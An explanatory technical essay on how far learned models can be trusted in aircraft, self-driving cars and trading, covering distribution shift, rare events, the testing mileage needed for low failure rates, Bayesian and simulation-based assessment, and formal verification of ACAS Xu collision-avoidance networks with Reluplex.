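# Trusting machine learning to fly aircraft, drive cars and trade in markets

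## Learned models, distribution shift and rare events

Machine learning is a way of making software in which engineers supply examples and a fitting procedure instead of writing out the rules. Engineers use it, or propose to use it, for tasks where mistakes can kill people or lose a great deal of money: finding a runway in a camera image, driving a car through a city with nobody at the wheel, deciding when to buy and sell shares. The case for relying on such software seems to differ from the case for ordinary software because a reviewer can check each rule in a hand-written program against a requirement, but cannot readily do the same with the millions of numbers inside a neural network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA (2026), in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, holds that nobody can separate a model's behaviour from the data and the learning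 process behind it, so much of the argument about trust concerns the data.

### Fitting a model and scoring it

A learned model is software whose behaviour comes from fitting to data rather than from hand-written rules. The glossary of EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning defines it as a function with adjustable parameters that turns inputs into outputs, and training as the process that sets those parameters.

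For example, *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) provides a public set of about 110,000 synthetic images of runways seen from an approaching aircraft, with each runway's position labelled. To train a landing camera's runway detector on these images, a computer passes an image through the function, which outputs a box around the supposed runway. A cost function measures the gap between that box and the labelled one as a single number, and the learning procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make that number smaller. After many rounds, the error on the training images is low, and the engineers usually freeze the parameters.

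A large enough model can memorise its training images, so low error on them is little evidence that it will work on new ones. Developers therefore keep back a test set of images that aren't used in training. Bougacha and colleagues reserved about half of their airports for testing, so that no runway in the test images appears in training. Otherwise the score would partly measure how well the model recognises places it was trained on.

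A detector that passes this test can find runways at unfamiliar airports in good weather. The test images show only good weather because some of the image sources cannot render night or storms, and Bougacha and colleagues kept to optimal conditions so that they could compare the sources. The score therefore doesn't measure how well the detector would find a runway in heavy rain after dark.

The average over a random sample estimates the average only for the population the sample came from. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that developers often assume training, test and operational data all come from the same distribution. They call this the closed-world assumption. EASA defines generalisation as the ability to perform well on unseen data, where "unseen" means new examples from the same distribution as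 the training set.

A model's average error can also change when familiar cases occur in different proportions. Bougacha and colleagues sampled aircraft positions and angles evenly across the permitted ranges, while real approaches presumably cluster near the ideal path. The average error over real landings could therefore differ from the test score even if no new kinds of image appear.

### When the conditions change

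Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which engineers trained or tested a model and those in which it is used. If x is an input and y is the right answer, p(x) describes how often each input occurs and p(y|x) describes which answer is right for a given input, and either can change.

In covariate shift, the input distribution p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with a classifier that learns from photographs of cats and dogs and must then sort cartoons of them. The label "cat" still applies to a cartoon cat. Night would cause this shift for the landing camera, because the pixels change but the runway's position does not. Hodge and colleagues give a similar example for driving, a vision model that learned from daytime images and then runs at night. They also list causes such as a blurred camera or a mounting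 that has begun to vibrate. In trading, a model might predict how far a large sell order will push down a share price, given the size of the order and how turbulent the market is. Suppose its developers fit it in a quiet year and turbulence then triples. The relation between order and price may well hold, but the model now has to work in conditions for which it had hardly any examples.

In concept shift, the right answer changes even though the inputs look the same. Suppose a learned model uses airspeed, weight and bank angle to warn pilots of a stall, the loss of lift when a wing meets the air too steeply. Ice on the wing raises the speed at which it stalls, so the model should warn at some readings that would be safe without ice. In driving, Hodge and colleagues list an American car imported to Britain under covariate shift because the vehicles, weather and road layouts differ, but the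 example also involves concept shift because the rules differ. Most American states let a driver turn right at a red light after stopping, and Britain does not. In trading, a price pattern that used to come before a rise may start to come before a fall, or stop predicting price changes.

The boundary between covariate shift and concept shift depends partly on which inputs the model has. If the stall model had an ice sensor, icing would be an unfamiliar value of a known input, which is covariate shift. EASA's glossary has a related entry, "novelty", for data that fall within the stated operating conditions but would have fallen outside them if the engineers had described those conditions with one more parameter. Much concept shift probably occurs because the inputs leave out something relevant.

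The distinction matters in practice because covariate shift changes the inputs, so out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising an input unlike the training data, may detect it. Pure concept shift leaves the inputs unchanged. *Available Guardrails* (2026) measured the consequences of this for models that may decline to answer when unsure. Comparing old inputs with new ones did not help correct the model. Recalibrating with newly labelled examples restored precision to 0.913 at a shift severity of 5%, but the model then answered only about half as many cases as before. At 10%, the recalibrated system declined to answer anything. Monitoring was also slow, detecting only 11.3% of a 2.5% shift over 2,000 probes.

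*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind of shift for any model that learns from examples, since no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the link between inputs and answers. Adapting to it requires new labelled examples. In trading these arrive quickly because the price change is soon known, but for the stall model they would arrive only when near-accidents happened.

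### When the conditions were always possible

A rare event is a situation so infrequent that the training and test data hold few or no examples of it. It can occur even if the world hasn't changed since the data was collected. *WOD-E2E* (2025) describes a dataset of difficult driving scenes from the robotaxi company Waymo. An automated search through driving data kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1% of the total, and human reviewers then rejected about 70% of those, leaving 0.03% of the total. A model that failed in every one of the remaining scenes and nowhere else would still score 99.97% on a test set that contained them in their natural proportion.

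Rare events make training harder, as well as testing. Liu and Feng (2022) explain why in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. At each step, the learning procedure estimates how to adjust the parameters by averaging over a batch of samples. Suppose that only a fraction ρ of the samples, the crashes and near misses, carries any information about safety. The ordinary samples contribute zero on average, but each one still adds noise. Liu and Feng show that the variance of the full average is at least 1/ρ times the variance of an estimate that counts only the critical samples' contributions. If one sample in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times larger, so the noise hides the useful signal.

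The proof assumes that each ordinary sample is as noisy as a critical one. Liu and Feng defend this assumption mainly for early training, when the network's parameters are still close to random, so the exact factor is less certain than the direction of the effect. They propose training only on critical samples, but warn that these must include near misses as well as crashes. Otherwise, training would penalize bad responses without rewarding good ones.

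Collecting more data does not by itself solve the problem of rare events. EASA wants a dataset to be both representative, meaning that its distribution resembles that of real use, and complete, meaning that it sufficiently covers all the intended conditions. These aims conflict when events are rare, because a representative sample of ordinary driving contains almost no emergencies, and adding enough to cover them makes the sample unrepresentative.

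Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to distinguish rare events from distribution shift. For a car designed for the European market, a Chinese sign is outside the intended operating conditions, and the sensible response is to keep the car out of China or retrain its model. A European sign that appears in only a few training images is within those conditions, so the makers need to collect more images of it.

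Night driving can be both a rare event and a covariate shift. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), which introduces another dataset of unusual driving scenes, classes night driving as rare because 88% of scenarios come from daytime. For a fleet that works mostly by day, a night trip is a rare event. If the operator moves the fleet to night service, the mix of inputs changes, which is covariate shift, and the model has to work in the conditions where it had the fewest examples.

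### Stating what a system is for and why it is safe

Engineers have three established tools for these problems. The first is the operational design domain, the stated set of conditions in which a system should work. The term began with automated cars, and EASA's version for aviation covers both the range and the distribution of each operating parameter. The domain for the landing camera of Bougacha and colleagues covers distances from 6,000 to 280 metres before the start of the runway, positions within three degrees of the centreline, descent angles between 1.8 and 5.2 degrees, and good weather.

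A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. As Hodge and colleagues describe it, developers derive requirements for each learned component from the hazards of the whole system, then show that each component meets them. Somebody must approve the case before deployment, and the operator must keep it up to date in service, because a change in the system's surroundings can invalidate it.

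A run-time monitor is a separate component that checks a model in use and can override it or hand over control. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of monitor. The first checks whether the system is inside its operational design domain, the second whether the input resembles the training data, and the third whether the model's internal signals and outputs look abnormal.

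None of these checks measures error directly. Dario and colleagues point out that a model can fail on inputs that closely resemble its training data and succeed on inputs that don't. For example, a car may be on the kind of road and in the weather it was designed for and still misread a sign.

### What a claim of trust must contain

"This system is safe" is too vague to check. EASA, following an aerospace guideline, defines reliability as the probability that an item performs a required function, under specified conditions, without failure, for a specified time. A usable claim about a learned model needs the same elements, plus a level of confidence in the failure rate under the stated conditions. A claim about a robotaxi might be that it has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, with 95% confidence, on the streets of one named city, except in snow or flood. The human rate is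 roughly one death per 100 million miles, according to Liu and Feng. For a trading model, the failure might be a daily loss above a fixed sum, and the conditions a range of market turbulence.

A confidence level is needed because testing is finite. A car that has driven 10,000 miles without a death and one that has driven 500 million both have an observed fatality rate of zero, but only the second record provides much evidence that the true rate is as low as that of human drivers. The mileage needed grows quickly as the rate to be demonstrated falls.

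This kind of confidence accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled for testing. It does not account for distribution shift, and *Available Guardrails* states that its formal guarantees apply to the distribution on which they were certified. A reliability claim is therefore worth very little unless it states the conditions under which it holds, however many nines it has, and someone has to keep checking those conditions while the system is in service.

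### Aircraft, roads and markets

Hodge and colleagues count a domain as safety-critical if a failure can harm people or the environment, or cause substantial economic loss. Aircraft and cars qualify because their failures can kill people. Trading qualifies only through economic loss, which is a weak reason on its own. Investors in a fund accept that it may lose their money, and the same criterion would make much ordinary business software safety-critical too.

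The better reason is that trading losses can spread. Many programs react to the same prices within fractions of a second, so one program's mistaken orders affect what the others do, and the damage can reach savers and companies with no connection to the firm at fault. Trading is safety-critical in the sense that a failure can impose large losses on people who never agreed to the risk. Losing money is still less serious than losing lives, so society should perhaps tolerate a much higher failure rate from a trading model than from an autopilot.

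The settings also differ in what can be done after a monitor raises an alarm. A trading firm can stop sending orders, but it still holds its existing positions, which may keep losing value. A car can stop, though this is less safe on a motorway than in a car park. An aircraft has to keep flying, so it needs a trustworthy backup that can take over control.

Markets also respond to the model, whereas weather does not change because a camera has become good at finding runways in it. Roads fall in between, since pedestrians who discover that driverless cars always yield may step out more boldly. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022), a study of fairness in automated decisions, shows that putting a predictor into use can itself cause concept shift, even when the inputs hold steady. The same mechanism applies to trading. If a model buys whenever a certain pattern points to a rise, its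 own buying lifts the price early, and rivals who find the same pattern compete away the remaining profit. Evidence about a trading model can therefore become outdated because people act on it, probably faster the more money they trade on it, while evidence about a landing camera on clear days should still be good next year if the camera and the runway markings stay the same.

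## How much testing a very low failure rate requires

A short calculation gives the amount of failure-free testing needed to support a claimed failure rate. Suppose a system has probability p of failing in each hour of use (or mile, or landing), independently of every other hour. The chance of no failure in one hour is 1 − p, so the chance of no failure in n hours is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very nearly e^(−pn) when p is small.

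Suppose a system runs for n hours without a failure. The 95% upper limit on its failure rate is the rate p at which this would have a 5% chance of happening. That chance is e^(−pn), and setting it equal to 0.05 gives p = −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. After 3,000 hours without a failure, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the system fails no more than once per 1,000 hours on average.

As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 95% confidence in a failure rate means that a system with a higher rate would have had at most a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. This is a weaker claim than a 95% probability that this particular system is good enough.

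The test also rejects many good systems. A system whose true failure rate is half the claimed limit finishes the test without a failure only 22% of the time, and one whose rate is a tenth of the limit does so 74% of the time. A single failure doesn't rule out the claim, but it raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the testing must run more than 50% longer.

### Aircraft, cars and trading models

Civil aviation's target for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this takes about 3 billion hours without such a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

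For cars, the standard figures come from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Their benchmark for automated cars was the 2013 US rate for human drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance automated cars would have to drive without a death, about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover it. At 50% confidence, a level the car industry sometimes uses for components, the distance drops to about 64 million miles.

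Some deaths will probably occur in any large fleet, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles a test needs when deaths occur during it. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, a test needs 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With 5 billion miles, the chance is 50%.

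| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human one (80% chance of detection) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

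Injuries and crashes are common enough for a few years of road testing to be informative. But a car could avoid most minor collisions and still do badly in the rare situations that kill people, so a low crash rate is only indirect evidence of a low death rate. The human benchmark also changes, from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013 and 1.20 in 2024.

A trading model's target can be far less strict, but even a modest one takes a long time to demonstrate. To show that its model exceeds a daily loss limit no more than once in 1,000 trading days, a firm needs 3,000 trading days without a breach. That takes about 12 years, and markets will probably have changed by then. Turbulent days also come in clusters, which violates the assumption that days are independent.

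### Repairs, voting and good practice

Engineers faced this problem long before they proposed putting neural networks in aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, Butler and Finelli considered ordinary programs that must have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

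Extrapolating from a program's improvement as programmers repair its faults, instead of testing the final version from scratch, would still take too long. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six experimental programs. One of them failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The extrapolation also assumes that a trend seen over six repairs still holds when failures are billions of times rarer, which nobody can check.

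Another approach is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently.

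Butler and Finelli argue that testing could never establish that versions fail independently at the level required. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if joint failures actually happen once in 10 million hours, a test lasting a century would probably still show none. The same objection applies to a learned model with a run-time monitor. Engineers can multiply the two failure rates only if the failures are independent, and fog may make both fail if both depend on a camera.

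Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered a wider range of evidence, including sound development methods and the record of earlier products from the same company. They concluded that each kind adds some confidence, but that even all of them combined often fall short by several orders of magnitude. They argued that a team might well build a system that fails once in a billion hours, but would not know it had done so until the system had been in service for a very long time.

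Littlewood and Strigini saw two ways to proceed. The first, which civil aviation had chosen, was to set no numerical target for software errors and require documented good practice instead. They objected that good practice does not establish the failure rate that the aircraft's risk analysis requires. They preferred the second, which was to design the surrounding system so that less depends on the software. For example, British nuclear guidelines of the time did not let anyone assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant also needed separate safety mechanisms.

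In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their earlier message and found that it still held. Some engineers had begun to cite it to defend aviation's approach, arguing that nobody should demand a number that nobody can demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini replied that if the evidence justifies only limited confidence, the public and the profession benefit from knowing that. They also said they had not set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its makers can afford.

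Good practice is probably an even weaker defence for learned models, because much of it consists of checking written rules, which these models don't have.

### Conditions that the test left out

All of these figures assume that the test conditions match those in service. Suppose instead that a car fails once in 10 million miles in ordinary conditions, which make up 99% of its driving, and once in 10,000 miles in dense fog, which makes up the other 1%. Its overall failure rate per mile is

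0.99 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶.

The overall failure rate is about 11 times the rate in clear weather, and 91% of the failures happen in fog. A test run only in clear weather would therefore give about one-eleventh of the overall rate, however long it lasted.

A test with the right share of fog would expose the problem fairly quickly, because the cars would fail about once every 900,000 miles. But if the share were too low, say 0.01% of the test miles, the measured rate would be 1.1 failures in 10 million miles and the fog failures would hardly show. Moving the cars to a city where fog makes up 1% of driving (a covariate shift) would then raise the failure rate tenfold.

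Developers can reduce the miles needed by deliberately testing in rare conditions such as fog. If a car drives 300,000 miles in fog without a failure, its failure rate in fog is probably no higher than 1 per 100,000 miles. If fog makes up 1% of normal driving, it then adds at most 1 failure per 10 million miles to the overall rate. Normal driving would have to cover 30 million miles to include that much fog. But this method works only for conditions that somebody has thought of and can find.

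### New versions of the software

A test record applies only to the version of the software that produced it. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles a month and receives an update every month. After 28 months without a death, it has covered 280 million miles, which meets the mileage requirement in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. But the combined record sets an upper bound only on the average death rate across all 28 versions. If the first 27 were perfect, the current one could cause 30 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 27 times the human rate, without the average exceeding that bound.

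To carry evidence over to a new version, engineers need a reason to believe that it is no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues describe one possible reason, which applies when a simple safety subsystem with no learned parts can bring the car to a safe stop if the learned software goes wrong. If that subsystem largely determines the crash rate, updating the learned software may make little difference. They call this a first approximation, because the new software makes different mistakes for the subsystem to catch.

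A long series of small improvements might also build trust. Littlewood and Strigini accept this argument for some machinery, where engineers can replace a weak part, test the new one and show that the whole has improved. But in large programs, repairs can eventually become as likely to introduce faults as to remove them. The argument is even weaker for neural networks, because retraining can change a network's behaviour in situations the engineers didn't mean to affect.

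Developers often point to a falling rate of disengagements, the occasions when a human driver takes over. In an earlier paper, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted trends to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, a period that included many updates. They recommended such trends for planning tests. The 2020 paper argues against using them for safety claims. They could mislead because takeovers also become rarer if the routes get easier or the drivers more trusting.

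### Counting what engineers already believe

Anyone who puts a car on a public road already knows something about how safe it is, and Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge. An assessor states how probable each failure rate seems before the test (the prior), then updates those probabilities with the results. When the data contain few or no failures, however, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and assessors may choose its shape mainly to make the mathematics easy.

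Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this problem by asking for less. In the version that Zhao and colleagues use, the assessor states only a probability θ that the system meets an engineering goal ε, plus a floor below which no real car's failure rate could fall. Many priors fit those statements, and the method uses whichever gives the lowest confidence in the claim. If the claim is that the rate is below some larger bound p, and n miles have passed without a failure, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at the goal and the rest just above p. The resulting confidence is

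θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

Here p is the human death rate, and the goal, ε, is 100 times lower. An assessor who begins 90% confident that the car meets the goal needs about 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. One who begins at 50% needs 273 million miles, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure. One who begins at 10% needs 477 million, and one who begins at 95% needs no testing.

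A death during the test changes the result greatly. With a floor of one death per 10¹⁵ miles, which Zhao and colleagues give as an example, the assessor who began at 90% needs about 1.6 billion miles. Under the worst prior in this case, a car that meets the goal is nearly perfect, so a death is strong evidence that this car doesn't meet it. The required mileage then depends on the floor, and few assessors could justify a precise value for it.

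The method is sound if its inputs are, so the main question is where 90% confidence could come from. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulation, verification of the conventional safety subsystem, and the record of similar systems that passed similar checks. Mathematical proofs about a neural network's outputs could also contribute. But Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting the relevant data, such as how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. Without such data, the starting confidence is largely judgement.

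Incomplete test data can also mislead assessors. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by staying inactive when it should act, and a log may not record which of these happened. They found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them conservatively. Identifying needless interventions is also difficult, because if the car brakes and nothing happens, somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking.

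### Simulating the dangerous miles

Simulation can supply far more miles than any fleet. By 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, compared with about 20 million driven on the road. Butler and Finelli had already found that testing faster than real time helps most with slow systems. If a program receives one input a month and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, reaching their target would take only 16 days. Flight control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so by the same calculation testing it would take over a million years.

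Their calculation assumes that test inputs occur as often as they do in real life. In importance sampling, the simulator instead produces dangerous situations far more often than they really occur, and the analyst compensates by giving those results less weight. In the fog example, a simulator might run half its miles in fog, 50 times the true share, and the analyst would count each fog failure as one-fiftieth of a failure. The estimate is still correct on average and needs far fewer miles. Feng, Liu and colleagues did this in *Nature* in 2023 by training simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments, and reported that it made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

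The weights are correct only if the analyst knows how common each situation is. If fog makes up 3% of driving instead of the assumed 1%, the true failure rate is nearly three times the estimate, and further simulation won't reveal the error. The estimate also leaves out any situation the simulator cannot produce. The simulated drivers and sensors must behave like real ones. Salako and Muhammad note that accelerated methods typically require validated simulation models, fully specified priors or detailed data on each failure.

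Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt was now about whether the test equipment and the method for judging each result were correct. That doubt limits how much confidence simulation can provide. Suppose engineers testing a self-driving car think there is a 10% chance that their simulator misrepresents something important. If they cautiously assume that the car is unsafe in that case, no number of simulated miles can raise their confidence in its safety above 90%.

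No method provides enough evidence before release, so some of it has to come from early service. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies, with rules that change as results arrive. Salako and Muhammad describe a more formal scheme by Bishop and colleagues, in which a small fleet's safe operation justifies a larger one, stage by stage. Starting with a small fleet limits the harm if the cars are less safe than expected. If they were ten times as deadly as human drivers, they would kill about one person on average in a first stage of 10 million miles, compared with about 30 over 275 million miles. Littlewood and Strigini consider it legitimate to accept a less demanding target early in a system's life, but they regard this as a political decision about acceptable risk.

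## Neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model's output meets a stated property for every input in a stated range, so it can cover infinitely many situations, while testing covers a finite number. Much of the research on such proofs has used a set of small neural networks that compute which way an uncrewed aircraft should turn to avoid another aircraft.

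### From a table of scores to a network

Large airliners must carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and advises them to climb or descend. ACAS X is its successor. According to the standard's scope text on GlobalSpec, an online catalogue of standards, ACAS Xa and Xo are for aircraft that now use TCAS, while ACAS Xu is for aircraft with a wider range of sensors and performance, such as uncrewed ones. ACAS Xu can also advise turns.

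The advice comes from an optimisation. Engineers build a model of encounters that gives the probability of every situation that could follow, given the current situation and the advisory issued. They assign a large penalty to near collisions and smaller penalties to disruptive alerts. Dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of an encounter, then calculates a large table of scores, one for each advisory in each situation. In flight, as the Flight Safety Foundation describes, the system estimates the aircraft's situation every second and looks up the scores. It then issues the advisory with the best score.

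The ACAS Xu table for turns describes a situation by seven quantities: the distance and direction of the other aircraft (the intruder), its relative heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict", meaning that no turn is needed, and left or right turns at 1.5 degrees per second (weak) or 3 degrees per second (strong).

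The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers made it 180 times smaller by dropping situations where the scores vary smoothly, but the remaining 600 million numbers still took up over 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network to reproduce the smaller table. The network has about 600,000 parameters and takes up 2.4 megabytes, roughly a thousandth of the space.

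This task differs from training a runway detector because the table contains the right answer for every situation it covers. Developers can train and test the network on the whole table, and the aim is to memorise it. Small errors still matter because the two best advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a slight error can swap them. Julian and colleagues therefore penalised errors more heavily if they made the best advisory look worse or another one look better. The network matched the table's turn advisories 72–74% of the time with an ordinary penalty and 90–94% with the new one. Its best advisory differed from the table's in about 2% of all situations.

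In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.27 in 10,000 with the network and 1.55 in 10,000 with the table. The network probably did better because its scores vary smoothly between the table's grid points, while the table uses the nearest point. Julian and colleagues warn that the simulated encounters concentrate on near misses, so the comparison might differ in ordinary traffic, especially for the number of alerts.

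The network also took about 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, replaced the single network with 45 small ones, one for each combination of nine vertical-separation times and five previous advisories. In 10 million simulated encounters, near collisions were 25% more likely with the first set of small networks than with an updated table. The researchers then removed a sudden jump from the training scores and accounted for adjustments that ACAS Xu makes to its scores in use. These changes reduced the probability of a near collision to 1.45 in 10,000, about the same as the table's 1.47.

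The standardised ACAS Xu uses tables, and the networks are research prototypes. The American standards body RTCA (2020) published the ACAS Xu standard in December 2020, and EUROCAE published the European counterpart, *ED-275 Vol. II* (2020), the same month. GlobalSpec's reproduction of the algorithm volume's scope text refers to "optimizing the lookup tables". According to GlobalSpec, the standard for ACAS Xa and Xo lets manufacturers depart from some requirements if they show that an alternative performs equally well, so a network may be allowed if somebody can produce that evidence.

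### How Reluplex searches for a violation

Simulations can miss bad advisories in situations that fall between the ones tested. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) therefore tried to prove properties of the 45 networks. Each network has five inputs, because the other two quantities determine which network to use. Each has 300 rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results, and outputs the total if it is positive or zero if it is negative.

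One property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet directly ahead and approaching fast. To prove this, Reluplex searches for a counterexample, an input in that range for which "clear of conflict" gets the best score. If it shows that none exists, the property holds throughout the range, including at untested values.

Everything in the network except the ReLUs is linear, and a standard algorithm, simplex, can solve systems of linear equations and inequalities efficiently. Each ReLU also becomes linear once we know whether its total is positive (the unit is active) or negative (inactive). So one way to prove a property is to split the problem into cases according to which ReLUs are active. Take a network with one input x, two ReLUs that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and an output that adds them. Suppose we want to show that the output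 never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. If only the first ReLU is active, the output is x, which is at most 1. If only the second is active, the output is −x, which is at most 1. If both or neither are active, x must be 0, so the output is 0.

Two ReLUs give four cases, but 300 give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids most of them by putting off the split. It treats the total going into each ReLU and the value coming out as separate variables, and lets them disagree for a while. Suppose it is looking for an x between 0 and 1 that makes the small network's output at least 0.5:

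1. It starts with every variable at 0 and raises the output to 0.5.
2. The output is the sum of the two ReLUs' values, so it raises the first ReLU's value to 0.5.
3. That value now disagrees with the total going into the ReLU, which is still 0, so it raises the total to 0.5, and x with it.
4. The total going into the second ReLU becomes −0.5, and its value stays at 0, as it should.

Everything now agrees, so x = 0.5 is an answer, and Reluplex has found it without splitting any cases.

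If Reluplex has to repair the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem and considers the active and inactive cases separately. It also keeps calculating upper and lower limits for each variable. If these limits show that a ReLU's total must be positive, the unit is active and needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the others. Reluplex solved all eight simple test problems, while the best general-purpose solver solved three within four hours.

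In the worst case, though, each additional ReLU still doubles the number of cases. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every network. Wider input ranges also take longer to check, because they leave more ReLUs undecided. In one test of whether small changes to an input could change the advisory, allowing changes ten times as large raised the time from 6 seconds to about 4 hours.

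Katz and colleagues checked ten properties:

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" is never worse than a fixed threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Violated by 35, proved for 1 |
| 3. Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved |
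| 4. Intruder close ahead, moving away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |
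| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved |
| 10. Intruder far away, in a different network from property 6: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |

The violation of property 8 was a real error. Reluplex found an input for which the network gave neither of the two permitted advisories, and the one it gave conflicted with the table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues planned to correct it by retraining the network.

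They decided that the violations of property 2 were acceptable. The networks tend to repeat the previous advisory, so after a turn they may advise another turn even if the intruder is far away. On this view the fault was in the property, not the networks, but the judgement is less reassuring because it was made after the result was known.

The time needed varied greatly. Property 3, which covers a narrow range, took about 11 minutes per network. Property 6, which covers most distances and directions, took 50 hours for one network.

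Newer tools have not removed this trade-off. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Reluplex scales less well than methods that calculate the set of outputs a network can reach. But it cites a 2023 comparison by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues that found no tool for collision avoidance that could both settle every case and scale to large problems. It also says that formal verification has proved selected properties, but not that a network agrees with an entire table. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, but still cites the ACAS Xu results as a sign of the technique's potential for real-world networks. As of 2026, complete proofs seem practical mainly for small networks and limited input ranges.

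### What a proof covers

A proof of this kind shows that for every input x in range R, the output satisfies property P. It does not depend on the input distribution p(x), so covariate shift within R cannot invalidate it. Suppose an operator moves its aircraft from quiet countryside to a busy area, where fast head-on encounters are 100 times more common. The simulated collision rates would no longer apply, but property 3 would still hold. The proof covers every encounter within R, including those that happen once in a billion flight hours.

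Property 3 applies only when both aircraft are flying faster than about 960 feet per second, so it gives no guarantee at lower speeds, where the network's behavior has to be checked another way. It also doesn't protect against concept shift. If damage makes the aircraft turn more slowly, the network's outputs still satisfy the property, but the advice may no longer be good enough to avoid a collision.

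The property may also leave out something important. Property 3 rules out "clear of conflict", but a network that always turned the aircraft towards the intruder could satisfy it. The ten properties together cover only part of what ACAS Xu has to do.

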